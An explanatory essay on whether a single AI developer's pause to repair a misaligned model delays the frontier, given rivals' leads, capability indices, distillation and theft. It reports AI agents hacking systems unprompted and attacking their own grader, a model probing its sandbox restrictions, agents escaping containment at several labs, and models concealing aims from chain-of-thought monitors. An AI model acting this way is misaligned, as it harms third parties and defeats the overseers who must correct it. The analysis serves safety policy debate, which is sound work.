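# Whether frontier AI capability keeps growing while one developer pauses to fix misalignment

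## What it means for an AI developer to pause

A pause in AI development is a temporary stop to a specified part of the work, such as training a new model, using it inside the company or releasing it to the public. Developers may pause because their security is weak or because they fear customers will misuse a product. They may also pause because a model is misaligned, meaning it tends to pursue ends or take actions that its developers did not intend and would not approve. The developer can then hold the model back while looking for a fix. A pause is unilateral if it does not depend on competitors pausing too. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused parts of their work in the second half of 2026 without waiting for rivals to agree.

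### The developers and their unreleased models

As of December 2026, the most capable models come from three American companies: Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini). Chinese companies are some months behind. In July, *New Chinese AI chatbot Kimi K3 rivals US leaders in the field* (Zimmermann, 2026) described one of them, Moonshot AI, as quickly catching up with Anthropic and OpenAI. The frontier is the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time, including in unreleased models. A frontier developer is a company whose best models are at that level or within about a year of it.

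The list may be longer than those four names, so quite a few other companies could carry on if one paused. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request that the US government support international work on ways to slow automated AI development. The signatories include the chief scientists of Meta AI and Thinking Machines and the chief executive of Safe Superintelligence.

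Frontier developers also hold stronger models than they release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described an internal model that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an old problem in geometry, and that only a limited group of staff could use. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed early evidence that the hacking ability of another unreleased model, Astra, might reach "Critical", a danger level in the company's own rulebook. Around the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Outsiders usually learn of such models only when the developer chooses to disclose them.

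### How a model is made and used

A large AI model begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous amount of text and other data through a neural network, which gradually gets better at predicting what comes next. This takes a very large number of specialised chips, often running for months. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not yet reliably do what a user asks.

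In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a program or proving a theorem, and a grader (often another program) scores each attempt. Training then strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. This stage turns a predictor of text into an agent that can work alone for hours. It can also teach the model to cheat, because training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score even when it doesn't achieve the intended result. Researchers call this reward hacking.

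Developers test what a model can do and how it behaves. They once did much of this testing shortly before release, but a model that can use tools and write code may do harm during training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

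Staff then start using the model inside the company, and much of that use goes toward building the next one. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that AI was already writing most of the code at major AI companies. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that by September this had become the main reason AI was advancing so much faster than before. So a company can withhold a model from every customer and still gain capability from it. Release is the last stage, and it may start with a few selected partners before the public gets access.

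These stages overlap. While one model serves customers, its successor may be in reinforcement learning and the model after that in pretraining, which is why a company can stop any one of them and continue the rest. The two companies that paused in 2026 did exactly that:

| Stage | What one company stopped or held back | What it continued |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Anthropic put off its next model from November to January | Smaller-scale research; sales of existing models |
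| Reinforcement learning | OpenAI stopped it for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale training and evaluations |
| Internal use | Anthropic set a 14-day wait before a new frontier model may help improve future ones | Other work on future models |
| Release | Anthropic held back general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved | Access to models already on sale |

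The Anthropic entries come from *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) also reported the 14-day waiting period after training, during which a new model may not be used to build more capable models.

Pauses can also be much smaller than these. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described new monitoring rules that require staff to pause a training run or evaluation if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert about it is a false alarm. Such a pause may stop one run for an afternoon while the company keeps using thousands of chips for other work.

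Saying that a company "has paused" therefore conveys little, since the company may still be moving quickly. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a monitoring group's finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. That finding came out before the company announced its pretraining delay, so it cannot show the delay's effect, but it gives an idea of the pace Anthropic was slowing from.

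Neither company has proposed to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He prefers pacing, which means slowing the growth of capability across developers without stopping it. Pacing needs several companies to act, usually with a government's help, whereas a single company can begin a unilateral pause immediately.

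### Misalignment, warning shots and repair

*Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes alignment as making AI systems behave in line with human values and intent. OpenAI's definition adds that the systems should respond to human oversight. This matters for a pause because a model that resists correction is harder to fix than one that only makes bad choices. Misalignment differs from misuse, in which a person uses an obedient model to cause harm. For example, a filter that refuses hackers' requests would not stop a model that starts hacking unprompted.

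In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They also tried to break into the grader that was scoring them. The damage was minimal, but the incident was one of Amodei's two main reasons for wanting to slow down, because he thought a more capable swarm with a similar level of misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. He feared that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. His forecast could well be wrong, but he is right to distinguish how badly a model behaves from how much it can do, because capability can grow while misalignment stays the same.

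An incident like this is a warning shot, meaning an event or finding that reveals a dangerous tendency before that tendency causes a catastrophe. A warning shot need not be public or do any damage. It can be a worrying result in a company's own tests, which competitors may never hear about.

Repairing a misalignment means finding its cause, correcting it and checking that the correction holds. The long-running OpenAI model that disproved the Erdős conjecture needed such a repair. During limited internal use, staff saw it looking for ways around the restrictions on its working environment, where earlier models would have given up and returned to the user. The company's existing tests had not caught this behavior. OpenAI paused access and turned the observed failures into new tests. It traced part of the cause to its models getting worse at remembering their instructions as a session grew longer.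 Training against that weakness produced a model that stayed aligned for longer. The company also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can halt it, since a series of individually acceptable steps may still lead to an outcome nobody would approve.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the tasks on which the model had misbehaved. They caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and the company judged those they missed to be of low severity, though it acknowledged that a replay does not always bring out the original misbehaviour. It then restored limited access. OpenAI did not say exactly how long the pause lasted, but by the time it published its account, about two months after announcing the mathematical result, the model had been back in use for several weeks. The repair took weeks and was fairly modest, since part of it was to catch bad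 actions more often, which is easier than removing the tendency behind them.

Other repairs could take far longer, such as fixing a model that had learned to hide its aims from the people checking it. Developers now rely heavily on reading a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning that it writes out before it acts. But as Fortune noted, research by Anthropic scientists and others has found that this text does not always accurately reflect the model's motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance of models learning to conceal their intentions there. If a model learned to do so anyway, retraining it until its written reasoning looked innocent would not show that the problem was fixed, because a model that had become better at lying would also pass that check. The developer would first need a dependable way to identify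 the model's actual aims, and nobody knows how long that research would take.

Amodei wrote that "even an extra year or two" of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. He was writing about the field's methods in general and did not claim that any particular fault could be fixed in that time. Still, his estimate suggests that the harder kind of repair would take years, and nobody in 2026 has announced a pause nearly that long.

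### Measuring the frontier

Whether a repair of two months or two years is slow depends on what other developers do in the meantime. A lead is the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Measuring a lead requires a common scale for comparing the two developers' capabilities.

The most useful scale for this purpose is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. Researchers normally compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, but a benchmark tends to stop distinguishing the best models within one to three years, as their scores approach full marks. The index combines 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into a single scale of general capability that stays useful for longer than any one benchmark.

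It works by assuming that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The slope, a, measures how sharply scores rise as capability grows. When a model's capability, C, equals a benchmark's difficulty, D, the expected score is 50%. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model at 160 should score about 73% on it, and a model at 170 about 88%. With a slope of 0.3, the same two models would score about 95% and nearly 100%, so strong models' scores would soon be too close together to distinguish them. Epoch AI estimates the difficulties statistically from models that have taken several of the same tests. It fits all the data jointly, so a model's capability value can shift slightly when new results are added.

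The scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI fixed it by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, and there is no maximum. Only differences between scores matter, and ten points should mean an equal advance anywhere on the scale. Practical ability can grow much faster than the score. When the index was launched, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the "time horizon" measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a given reliability. If that relation still held, a model eight points ahead could complete tasks about three times as long. In 2026, Epoch AI found that the best closed models led the best open-weight ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download, by an average of eight points, or about four months.

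Epoch AI's index usually leaves out unreleased models, because it scores a model only if there are at least four benchmark results for it, and companies usually publish none for models they keep to themselves. The true frontier is therefore above the highest published score, by an amount that outsiders do not know. A developer that paused only its releases would show no progress on the index even if its internal models kept improving.

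The index also does not measure danger directly. Two models with the same score may differ completely in whether they follow instructions. A specialised model may have a low general score but be very capable in its own domain, which is a serious gap if that domain is hacking. Epoch AI publishes a separate cyber index that draws on tests outside the general one. This helps identify models that are good at hacking, but it does not show whether a model follows instructions.

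Given these limits, a pause to fix misalignment could use up much of a developer's lead. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the gap between American frontier companies seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve. Some repairs can be finished within gaps of that size, but others clearly take longer. In *Pacing the Frontier*, employees wrote that every company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that pauses despite this pressure gains time to work on its own models but has no control over anyone else's.

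## Why the repair races the whole field

A company that withholds a misaligned model until it has fixed it has dealt with that one model. It may not have given the world any more time, because another company could build something just as capable, and just as misaligned, before the repair ends. The level to watch is the danger threshold, meaning the capability at which a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe that people could not contain. The argument goes like this:

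1. Repairing a misalignment takes time.
2. Any developer's model could cause a catastrophe if it is misaligned and past the danger threshold.
3. Competitors keep improving their models during the repair.
4. Neither the warning that prompted the repair nor the fix that comes out of it reaches competitors automatically.
5. The time available for the repair therefore depends on when the frontier reaches the danger threshold, whichever developer gets it there.

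Anyone who accepts the first four statements more or less has to accept the fifth, so the disagreement is about the first four. All are plausible as of late 2026, but each could turn out to be false.

### What would make the premises false

A repair would take almost no time if the developer already had the fix, or could return to an older, well-behaved model without losing much. Some faults may be like that, and OpenAI needed only weeks to repair its long-running model. But a developer can also discover a fault late, when there is more to undo. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI spent months training models that had access to what amounted to a shared message board, and discovered this only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face.

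In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even allowing for the companies' plans to have AI speed up the safety research. He concludes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. His estimate and the one for correcting a single observed fault in one model can both be right, because his is for a much bigger repair.

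The danger would be limited to one company only if its rivals were too far behind to build a dangerous model, or if its fault were peculiar to the way it trains. Events in the summer of 2026 count against the second possibility. LawAI (2026), the Institute for Law & AI, listed serious containment failures, in which AI agents got out of the environments meant to confine them, at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, all announced within a few weeks. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had been its own. A containment failure is well short of a catastrophe, and the causes may have differed between organisations, but the list gives little reason to think the problem was unique to OpenAI.

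Good defences could also make the second premise false. In his November essay, Amodei argued that well-built AI systems are likely to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI. If defenders could contain attacks that nobody can contain today, the danger threshold would rise, perhaps out of reach for a while. This doesn't obviously favour pausing, though, because a developer in the middle of a long repair has to defend itself with the models it already trusts, while attackers may have newer ones.

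The third premise, that competitors keep going, is the most disputed. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing consensus among American AI leaders that they might soon need to slow down, but that no lab could risk doing so alone. Lawfare cites earlier work by Amanda Askell (a philosopher who has worked at OpenAI and Anthropic) and others that called this a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. Lawfare adds that each lab may think it is more careful than its competitors and so conclude that it should be the one to continue.

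AI development may not be a true prisoner's dilemma, in which a company would carry on even if it were certain that its rivals would stop. A company that seriously believed its next model could kill everyone would have little reason to build it once the others had stopped, and its main problem would be finding out whether they had. In that case, a pause by one company might persuade others to follow, and the third premise would be false.

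*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) proposes a pause designed around this possibility. A frontier company would stop its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capability experiments, and move the staff to alignment and product work. If its rivals did not follow, it would resume. This is a conditional pause, one that starts, continues or ends according to a stated condition. Irving was replying to the blogger Scott Alexander, who had criticised what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Alexander complained that its supporters have "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*). Irving's version does plan for that case, in which the company would lose some months before resuming.

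Irving's proposal would be difficult to carry out. Rivals can say they have stopped training while their unreleased models keep improving, and the pausing company would have to decide what the evidence meant. Irving accepts that such a promise commits a company to act on ambiguous evidence, and that companies tend not to do so. His proposal therefore limits what a company loses if the third premise is true, but gives little reason to think the premise false.

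The fourth premise would be false if a law made every developer report its warnings and adopt the fixes that worked. Without such a law, a company can publish its safety methods and others can adopt them, as Amodei hopes, but someone at each competitor has to take the finding seriously and spend money on it.

### The company's own danger and everyone else's

A company that stops training and using its model can largely remove the danger of that model causing a catastrophe, provided nobody steals a copy. But the pause leaves in place the danger that a competitor's model will cause one.

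In February 2026, Anthropic used this distinction to justify dropping its commitment to pause when it could not put adequate safeguards in place. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, reports the company's argument that the level of catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down while others carried on, less responsible companies could take the lead, and it would lose its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". In its new risk reports, the company estimates both the overall risk and the marginal risk, which is roughly what its own models add to the danger that competitors' models already pose.

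A pause by one company reduces the overall risk much more if that company poses most of the risk. Suppose, for illustration, that five companies each have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe over the next year, independently of one another. The overall risk is about 9.6%. If one of them pauses for the whole year, the overall risk falls only to about 7.8%, because the other four are still working. Now suppose that one company has an 8% chance and the other four have 0.5% each. The overall risk is about the same, at 9.8%, but a year-long pause by the most dangerous company cuts it to about 2%.

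The second case is more realistic when a single company is far ahead, so that only its models are near the danger threshold, or when it has found a severe fault that its rivals don't share. Most of the danger then comes from its own models, and it should stop even if nobody else will. The first case is more realistic when several companies are level and train their models in similar ways. Most of the danger then comes from the other companies, so a lone pause removes only a small part of the risk. A company can also move from one case to the other during a single repair, since it may be the only one with a dangerous model in the first month but one of several by the twelfth.

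The problem with this reasoning is that each company in the five-way case can truthfully say that the others account for most of the risk. If all five therefore carry on, the risk stays at 9.6%, although they could have removed it by stopping together. Williams and Freund saw a related problem in Anthropic's old policy, which had an escape clause for when competitors failed to match its safeguards. If the company had kept its promise to pause and relied on that clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must now approve any report that relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. This offers some protection, but the company still largely assesses itself.

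Williams and Freund agree with Anthropic that the collective action problem is real. They also think dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. These views are compatible because the collective action problem concerns the danger from everyone else.

### The smaller of the repair and the lead

How much time a pause gains against everyone else depends mainly on the lead. Imagine one leader and one rival, both improving at the same steady pace. The leader is L months ahead and pauses for R months. Without the pause, the leader would reach the danger threshold at some date T, and the rival would reach it at T + L. With the pause, the leader gets there at T + R instead. The frontier reaches the threshold as soon as either of them does, so:

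delay to the frontier = the smaller of R and L

If the rival pauses and the leader doesn't, the leader still arrives at T, so the delay is zero however long the pause lasts. The pause does still remove the danger from the rival's own models.

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record Epoch Capabilities Index score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Suppose the leader starts at 174 and the rival at 169, both gain 14 points a year, and the danger threshold is 188. The figure of 188 is only illustrative, because nobody knows which score, if any, marks the threshold.

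The leader has 14 points to go and would arrive in 12 months. The rival has 19 to go and would arrive in 16.3, so the lead is 4.3 months. In the lower half of the table, the pace doubles to 28 points a year.

| Points gained per year | Length of the leader's pause | Leader reaches 188 | Rival reaches 188 | Delay to the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | None | Month 12 | Month 16.3 | None |
| 14 | 3 months | Month 15 | Month 16.3 | 3 months |
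| 14 | 9 months | Month 21 | Month 16.3 | 4.3 months |
| 28 | None | Month 6 | Month 8.1 | None |
| 28 | 3 months | Month 9 | Month 8.1 | 2.1 months |
| 28 | 9 months | Month 15 | Month 8.1 | 2.1 months |

At the slower pace, a three-month repair ends before the rival catches up, so every month of it delays the frontier. During a nine-month repair, the rival catches up after 4.3 months, and the rest of the pause changes only who is in front. When the developer that paused restarts, it is still at 174 and the rival is at 179.5. The former leader has a tested fix for a model 5.5 points behind the best in the world, and no assurance that the rival has the fix too.

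Doubling the pace halves the time a company has to fix a problem before it loses its lead. The same five-point lead on the index now gives it only 2.1 months, too little for the three-month repair. This case is plausible, given the finding that Anthropic was developing its AI twice as quickly as a year earlier.

The five-point gap is a generous estimate. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found those two models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, level at the top of the index. If the companies' unreleased models are also level, L is roughly zero and neither company can delay the frontier by pausing alone. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a LessWrong post, predicts that Anthropic will have less than a month of lead to use up when it most needs one. With so short a lead, the leader can't achieve Lifland's many years of slowdown by pausing alone, because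 a five-year pause would delay the frontier no more than a five-month one. Lifland says the American lead over China is nowhere near long enough, so he thinks international coordination is probably necessary.

A company can delay only as long as its lead lasts, so it can seem sensible for a safety-minded company to build as large a lead as possible and then use that time for repair. CA23 believes that Anthropic is doing this and thinks the strategy is deeply flawed. Alexander wants to keep a similar option open in case a global pause fails. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik (2026) quotes him in *Contra Scott on SURA* as wanting the careful companies to release their AI "at the last possible moment" before the reckless ones beat them. Amodei denies that his "Race to the Top" means rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI.

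Such a sprint gives the leader more time before the rival reaches the same level, but it doesn't delay the rival. Suppose the leader speeds up to 21 points a year and reaches 188 in month 8 instead of month 12. By the formula, its lead over the rival at that level grows from 4.3 months to 8.3, but the rival still reaches 188 in month 16.3.

The leader gains four more months with a model capable enough to be worth studying, which may be valuable. Amodei compared alignment work on the weak models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But a model at the danger threshold also exists for four more months, possibly with an undetected fault. And any company that considers itself the careful one can make the same case for speeding up. Vitalik makes a similar objection. He thinks Alexander's plan, though well intentioned, amounts in practice to the same thing as an openly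 domineering race for power.

### What the formula leaves out

The weakest assumption in the calculation is that the rival's pace stays the same whatever the leader does. Some of a follower's progress may be spillover from another developer's models, publications, staff or stolen secrets. If the leader stops producing anything to learn from, the follower may slow down. It may also decide to pause. Or it may take the opportunity to speed up, perhaps by hiring the leader's frustrated researchers or winning its customers.

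Rivals' reactions to a pause can matter as much as the leader's lead. The nine-month pause above delayed the frontier by 4.3 months. If the rival's pace fell from 14 points a year to 10 during the pause, the delay would grow to 6.9 months, and if it rose to 18, the delay would shrink to 1.7 months. If the rival also stopped for those nine months, the delay would be the full nine months. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field", which suggests that a leader's pause should slow its followers at least a little.

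With several rivals, L is the lead over the nearest one that keeps going. This hurts a developer that pauses alone in a crowded field, but it makes a joint pause more useful. For example, a third company at 167 points would reach 188 in month 18. If the top two paused together for nine months, the frontier would be delayed by six months, compared with 4.3 months if the leader paused alone.

The position of the danger threshold is unknown, but it doesn't change the length of the delay as long as both companies improve at the same steady pace. Moving the threshold from 188 to 200, for example, postpones both arrivals equally. The position does strongly affect whether the pause comes in time. If the threshold were at 172, the leader would already be past it, and the rival would reach it in 2.6 months. A pause would still remove the leader's part of the danger, but not the rival's. The threshold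 may also differ between companies, since a misaligned model can do less damage under good monitoring than with none.

R is also harder to estimate than it seems, because it should count only the months by which the pause sets the leader back. A company that stops one stage of development while continuing the others is set back by less than the length of the pause. Even a complete stop may set the company back by less than its full length if new chips keep arriving, because the company can then restart with more computing power than before.

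Finally, the calculation assumes a steady pace, but progress speeds up when AI helps to build AI. Estimating the lead from the follower's current pace therefore makes it seem longer than it is. A rival that gained 14 points a year at the start of the pause but averaged a rate of 20 a year over the following months would close a five-point gap in three months, not 4.3. A leader that stopped using its best model for research would also lose the help that its rivals still got from theirs.

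The same help could shorten the repair. At the doubled pace, a three-month repair would fit inside the 2.1-month lead again if AI sped up the repair by a factor of about 1.4. That seems achievable for a fault that people can observe and test for, like the one in OpenAI's long-running model. The speedup is much harder to rely on if the company suspects its AI of hiding its aims, because the company would need help from an AI it doesn't trust to check whether the repair had worked.

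## How closely rivals follow the leader, and how much they depend on it

The developer's lead limits what a lone pause can achieve. In the November passage that StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei said the lead was rarely more than a few months over American rivals or six to twelve months over Chinese ones. He may know more than outsiders because he can see his own company's unreleased models, but he also has policies to argue for. Public measurements support his estimate for American companies. For Chinese companies, they mostly show a lead of three to seven months, which is consistent with his estimate because he was giving an upper limit rather than an average.

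### The gap between American companies

In the data behind its May 2026 comparison of open and closed models, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro a score of 159 on its capabilities index. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156 and Meta's Muse Spark scored 155. The four-point gap between first and last equals less than four months of progress at 14 points a year, the pace in the earlier examples. The order is also uncertain because the margins of error overlap heavily.

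The order also changes quickly. In early November, Bogaart and colleagues put the probability that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was more capable than Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at only 72%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra erased the lead of just over four months that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 had opened. OpenAI clearly didn't do four months of work in a few weeks, so it presumably had the new model well under way when Anthropic set the record. Much of the apparent lead therefore came from the timing of releases.

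Which company is ahead also depends on the skill. When GPT-6 Astra led the general index, it scored 164 points for software engineering, against 167 for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from eleven fields but called it bad at software engineering. This matters for a pause because a company that is second overall may be first in the skill that most speeds up its own research.

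### The lead over Chinese models

Most published comparisons are between open-weight and closed models. They are a rough guide to the American lead over China, since the best open-weight models are Chinese, but some American companies release open weights and some Chinese ones don't.

For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took that day's best open-weight model and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It repeatedly resampled its benchmark data, recalculated the scores, and counted the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. This test is generous, because a model can pass it while probably being worse. A stricter version requires the open model's central estimate to be higher than the closed model's.

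Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a different scale, the Progress Index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each major open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten its score. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had already reached. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, had 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached.

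Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports a further estimate, for hacking alone, from the UK's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives another.

| Comparison with the best closed models | Date | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, generous test | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, general capability, strict test | January to May 2026 | 6 months |
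| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 3 December 2026 | 177 days |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking, in Semafor | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Epoch AI's stricter figure is probably the better one for judging a pause. Its average gap of eight points (90% confidence interval 7 to 11) equals nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Other measures are hard to convert into time. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's finding that Chinese models trailed US models by 6% in June, down from 9% in May. That is a difference in scores, so its equivalent in months depends on how fast the scores are rising.

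The lag in Raschka's comparison measures how long ago the leader reached the follower's present level, not the leader's lead, which is how long the follower still needs to reach the leader's present level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model that was 3.4 months old, but the best closed model by then scored nine points higher on the same index.

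A follower's lag also grows by a day every day until it releases a new model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December, although the model hadn't changed. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Willison (2026) put the model three points behind the leader on another Artificial Analysis index in October. By 4 December, the gap was 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). A company deciding whether it could pause for three months to fix its model might have reached opposite conclusions six weeks apart.

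### What the scores leave out

Unreleased models can make the leader's true lead longer or shorter than the published one. It is longer if the leader holds back more than its followers do. If a follower holds back more, the leader could start a pause believing it is months ahead when it has no lead.

Followers may also look better on tests than they are in use. Developers can train with well-known public benchmarks in mind, which raises those scores more than it raises general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on nine public benchmarks and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Open models were four to six months behind on the public tests but eight to ten on the private ones. Epoch AI says its own estimate may be too low for the same reason. The private figures fall within Amodei's range of six to twelve months.

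However, a longer general lead does not guarantee safety in the meantime. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and used them to build working attacks on six recent versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. That is well short of an uncontainable catastrophe, but a follower some months behind the frontier can evidently do serious damage.

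The most important factor these scores leave out is computing power. Two followers with the same score today will catch up at very different speeds if one has many more chips. Chips limit how large a model a company can train, how many experiments it can run and how many AI agents it can put to work on research. According to Bogaart and colleagues, the United States has received 72% of the computing power supplied by AI chips worldwide since 2022, and China about 10%. An American company that is four points behind would therefore probably catch up sooner than a Chinese company at the same score.

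Chinese developers can use more computing power than the chips inside China provide, because they also rent it abroad. They may also need less of it. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap* that analysts partly credit their progress to efficiency. American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of advancing by training on American models.

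### What followers take from the leader

In distillation, a follower sends the leader's more capable model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is cheaper than discovering from scratch how to get such answers, but it works less well as the follower catches up, because there is less left to learn.

If a leader pauses, a follower that relies on distillation should therefore slow down as it gets closer. Suppose it is eight points behind and both companies were gaining 14 points a year before the pause. It would gain *a* points a year without any help, and the rest of its progress is proportional to the remaining gap. Once the leader stops, the time the follower needs to draw level is:

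years to catch up = (1/k) × ln(1 + 8k/a), where k = (14 − a)/8

| Points a year the follower would gain unaided | Time to catch up with a paused leader |
|---|---|
| 14 | 6.9 months |
| 10 | 8.1 months |
| 6 | 10.2 months |
| 2 | 15.6 months |

The proportions are illustrative, but they suggest that a follower's partial dependence on the leader gives the leader only moderately more time. A follower that got more than half its progress from the leader would still catch up in about ten months. The leader would have years only if the follower could barely improve by itself.

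The calculation also assumes that the follower has only one company to learn from. If Anthropic paused alone, a Chinese developer could distil OpenAI's or Google's newer models instead. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American development would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse models and algorithms to steal. That proposal would slow all the American frontier companies together, so its reasoning gives much less support to a pause by one company.

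Theft can close a gap much faster than distillation. A rival that stole the leader's weights, or trained parameters, would have the leader's present capability as soon as it could run them. It would also get the misalignment, without any later repairs. A company that pauses to fix a model but guards the weights poorly may let a competitor use the unfixed version. Anthropic evidently worries about theft, since Amodei gave better security for its weights as one of the two main reasons for delaying its next model.

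Supporters of safety research want companies to publish their work because publication can spread a finished fix to other companies. But the AI Futures Project thinks most research will probably mix safety and capability work, so a company that published everything from its work on a fix might help its rivals build stronger models as well as safer ones. To avoid that, it would need to share the fix and the evidence that it works without revealing much else about how it trains its models.

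Knowledge also spreads through hiring. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them, and that those companies then take more interest in those practices. If a pause leaves capability researchers with little to do, they could also move to a rival and take technical knowledge with them. RogerDearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, read Amodei's essay as saying that Anthropic had moved a significant number of its researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. Such a move would slow Anthropic's own models without sending those researchers to a competitor.

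The leader's success may also help its followers raise money. When a company earns a lot from a new model, investors have more reason to fund the next-best developer, and they would have less reason if the leader paused. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) treats the long-term contest between open and closed models as more about economics than ability, because investment depends on real revenue. A short pause would probably change little, because investors who expect the leader to resume in six weeks have no obvious reason to abandon its rivals.

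### Chinese developers as a test

In the second half of 2026, American companies made their models harder to distil. This is a partial test of how much followers depend on the leader, because Chinese developers' progress should have slowed if they relied heavily on distillation.

In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, the Chinese commentator 佘 (2026) describes more than two quiet months after Kimi K3's success in July. Chinese developers released only faster, cheaper models, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google released a series of flagship models. Critics took this as confirmation that the Chinese companies had been copying. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, despite the stronger defences against copying, and 佘 considers the release a direct counter-example to the critics' claim. Moonshot had already attributed K3's progress to its own changes in model design.

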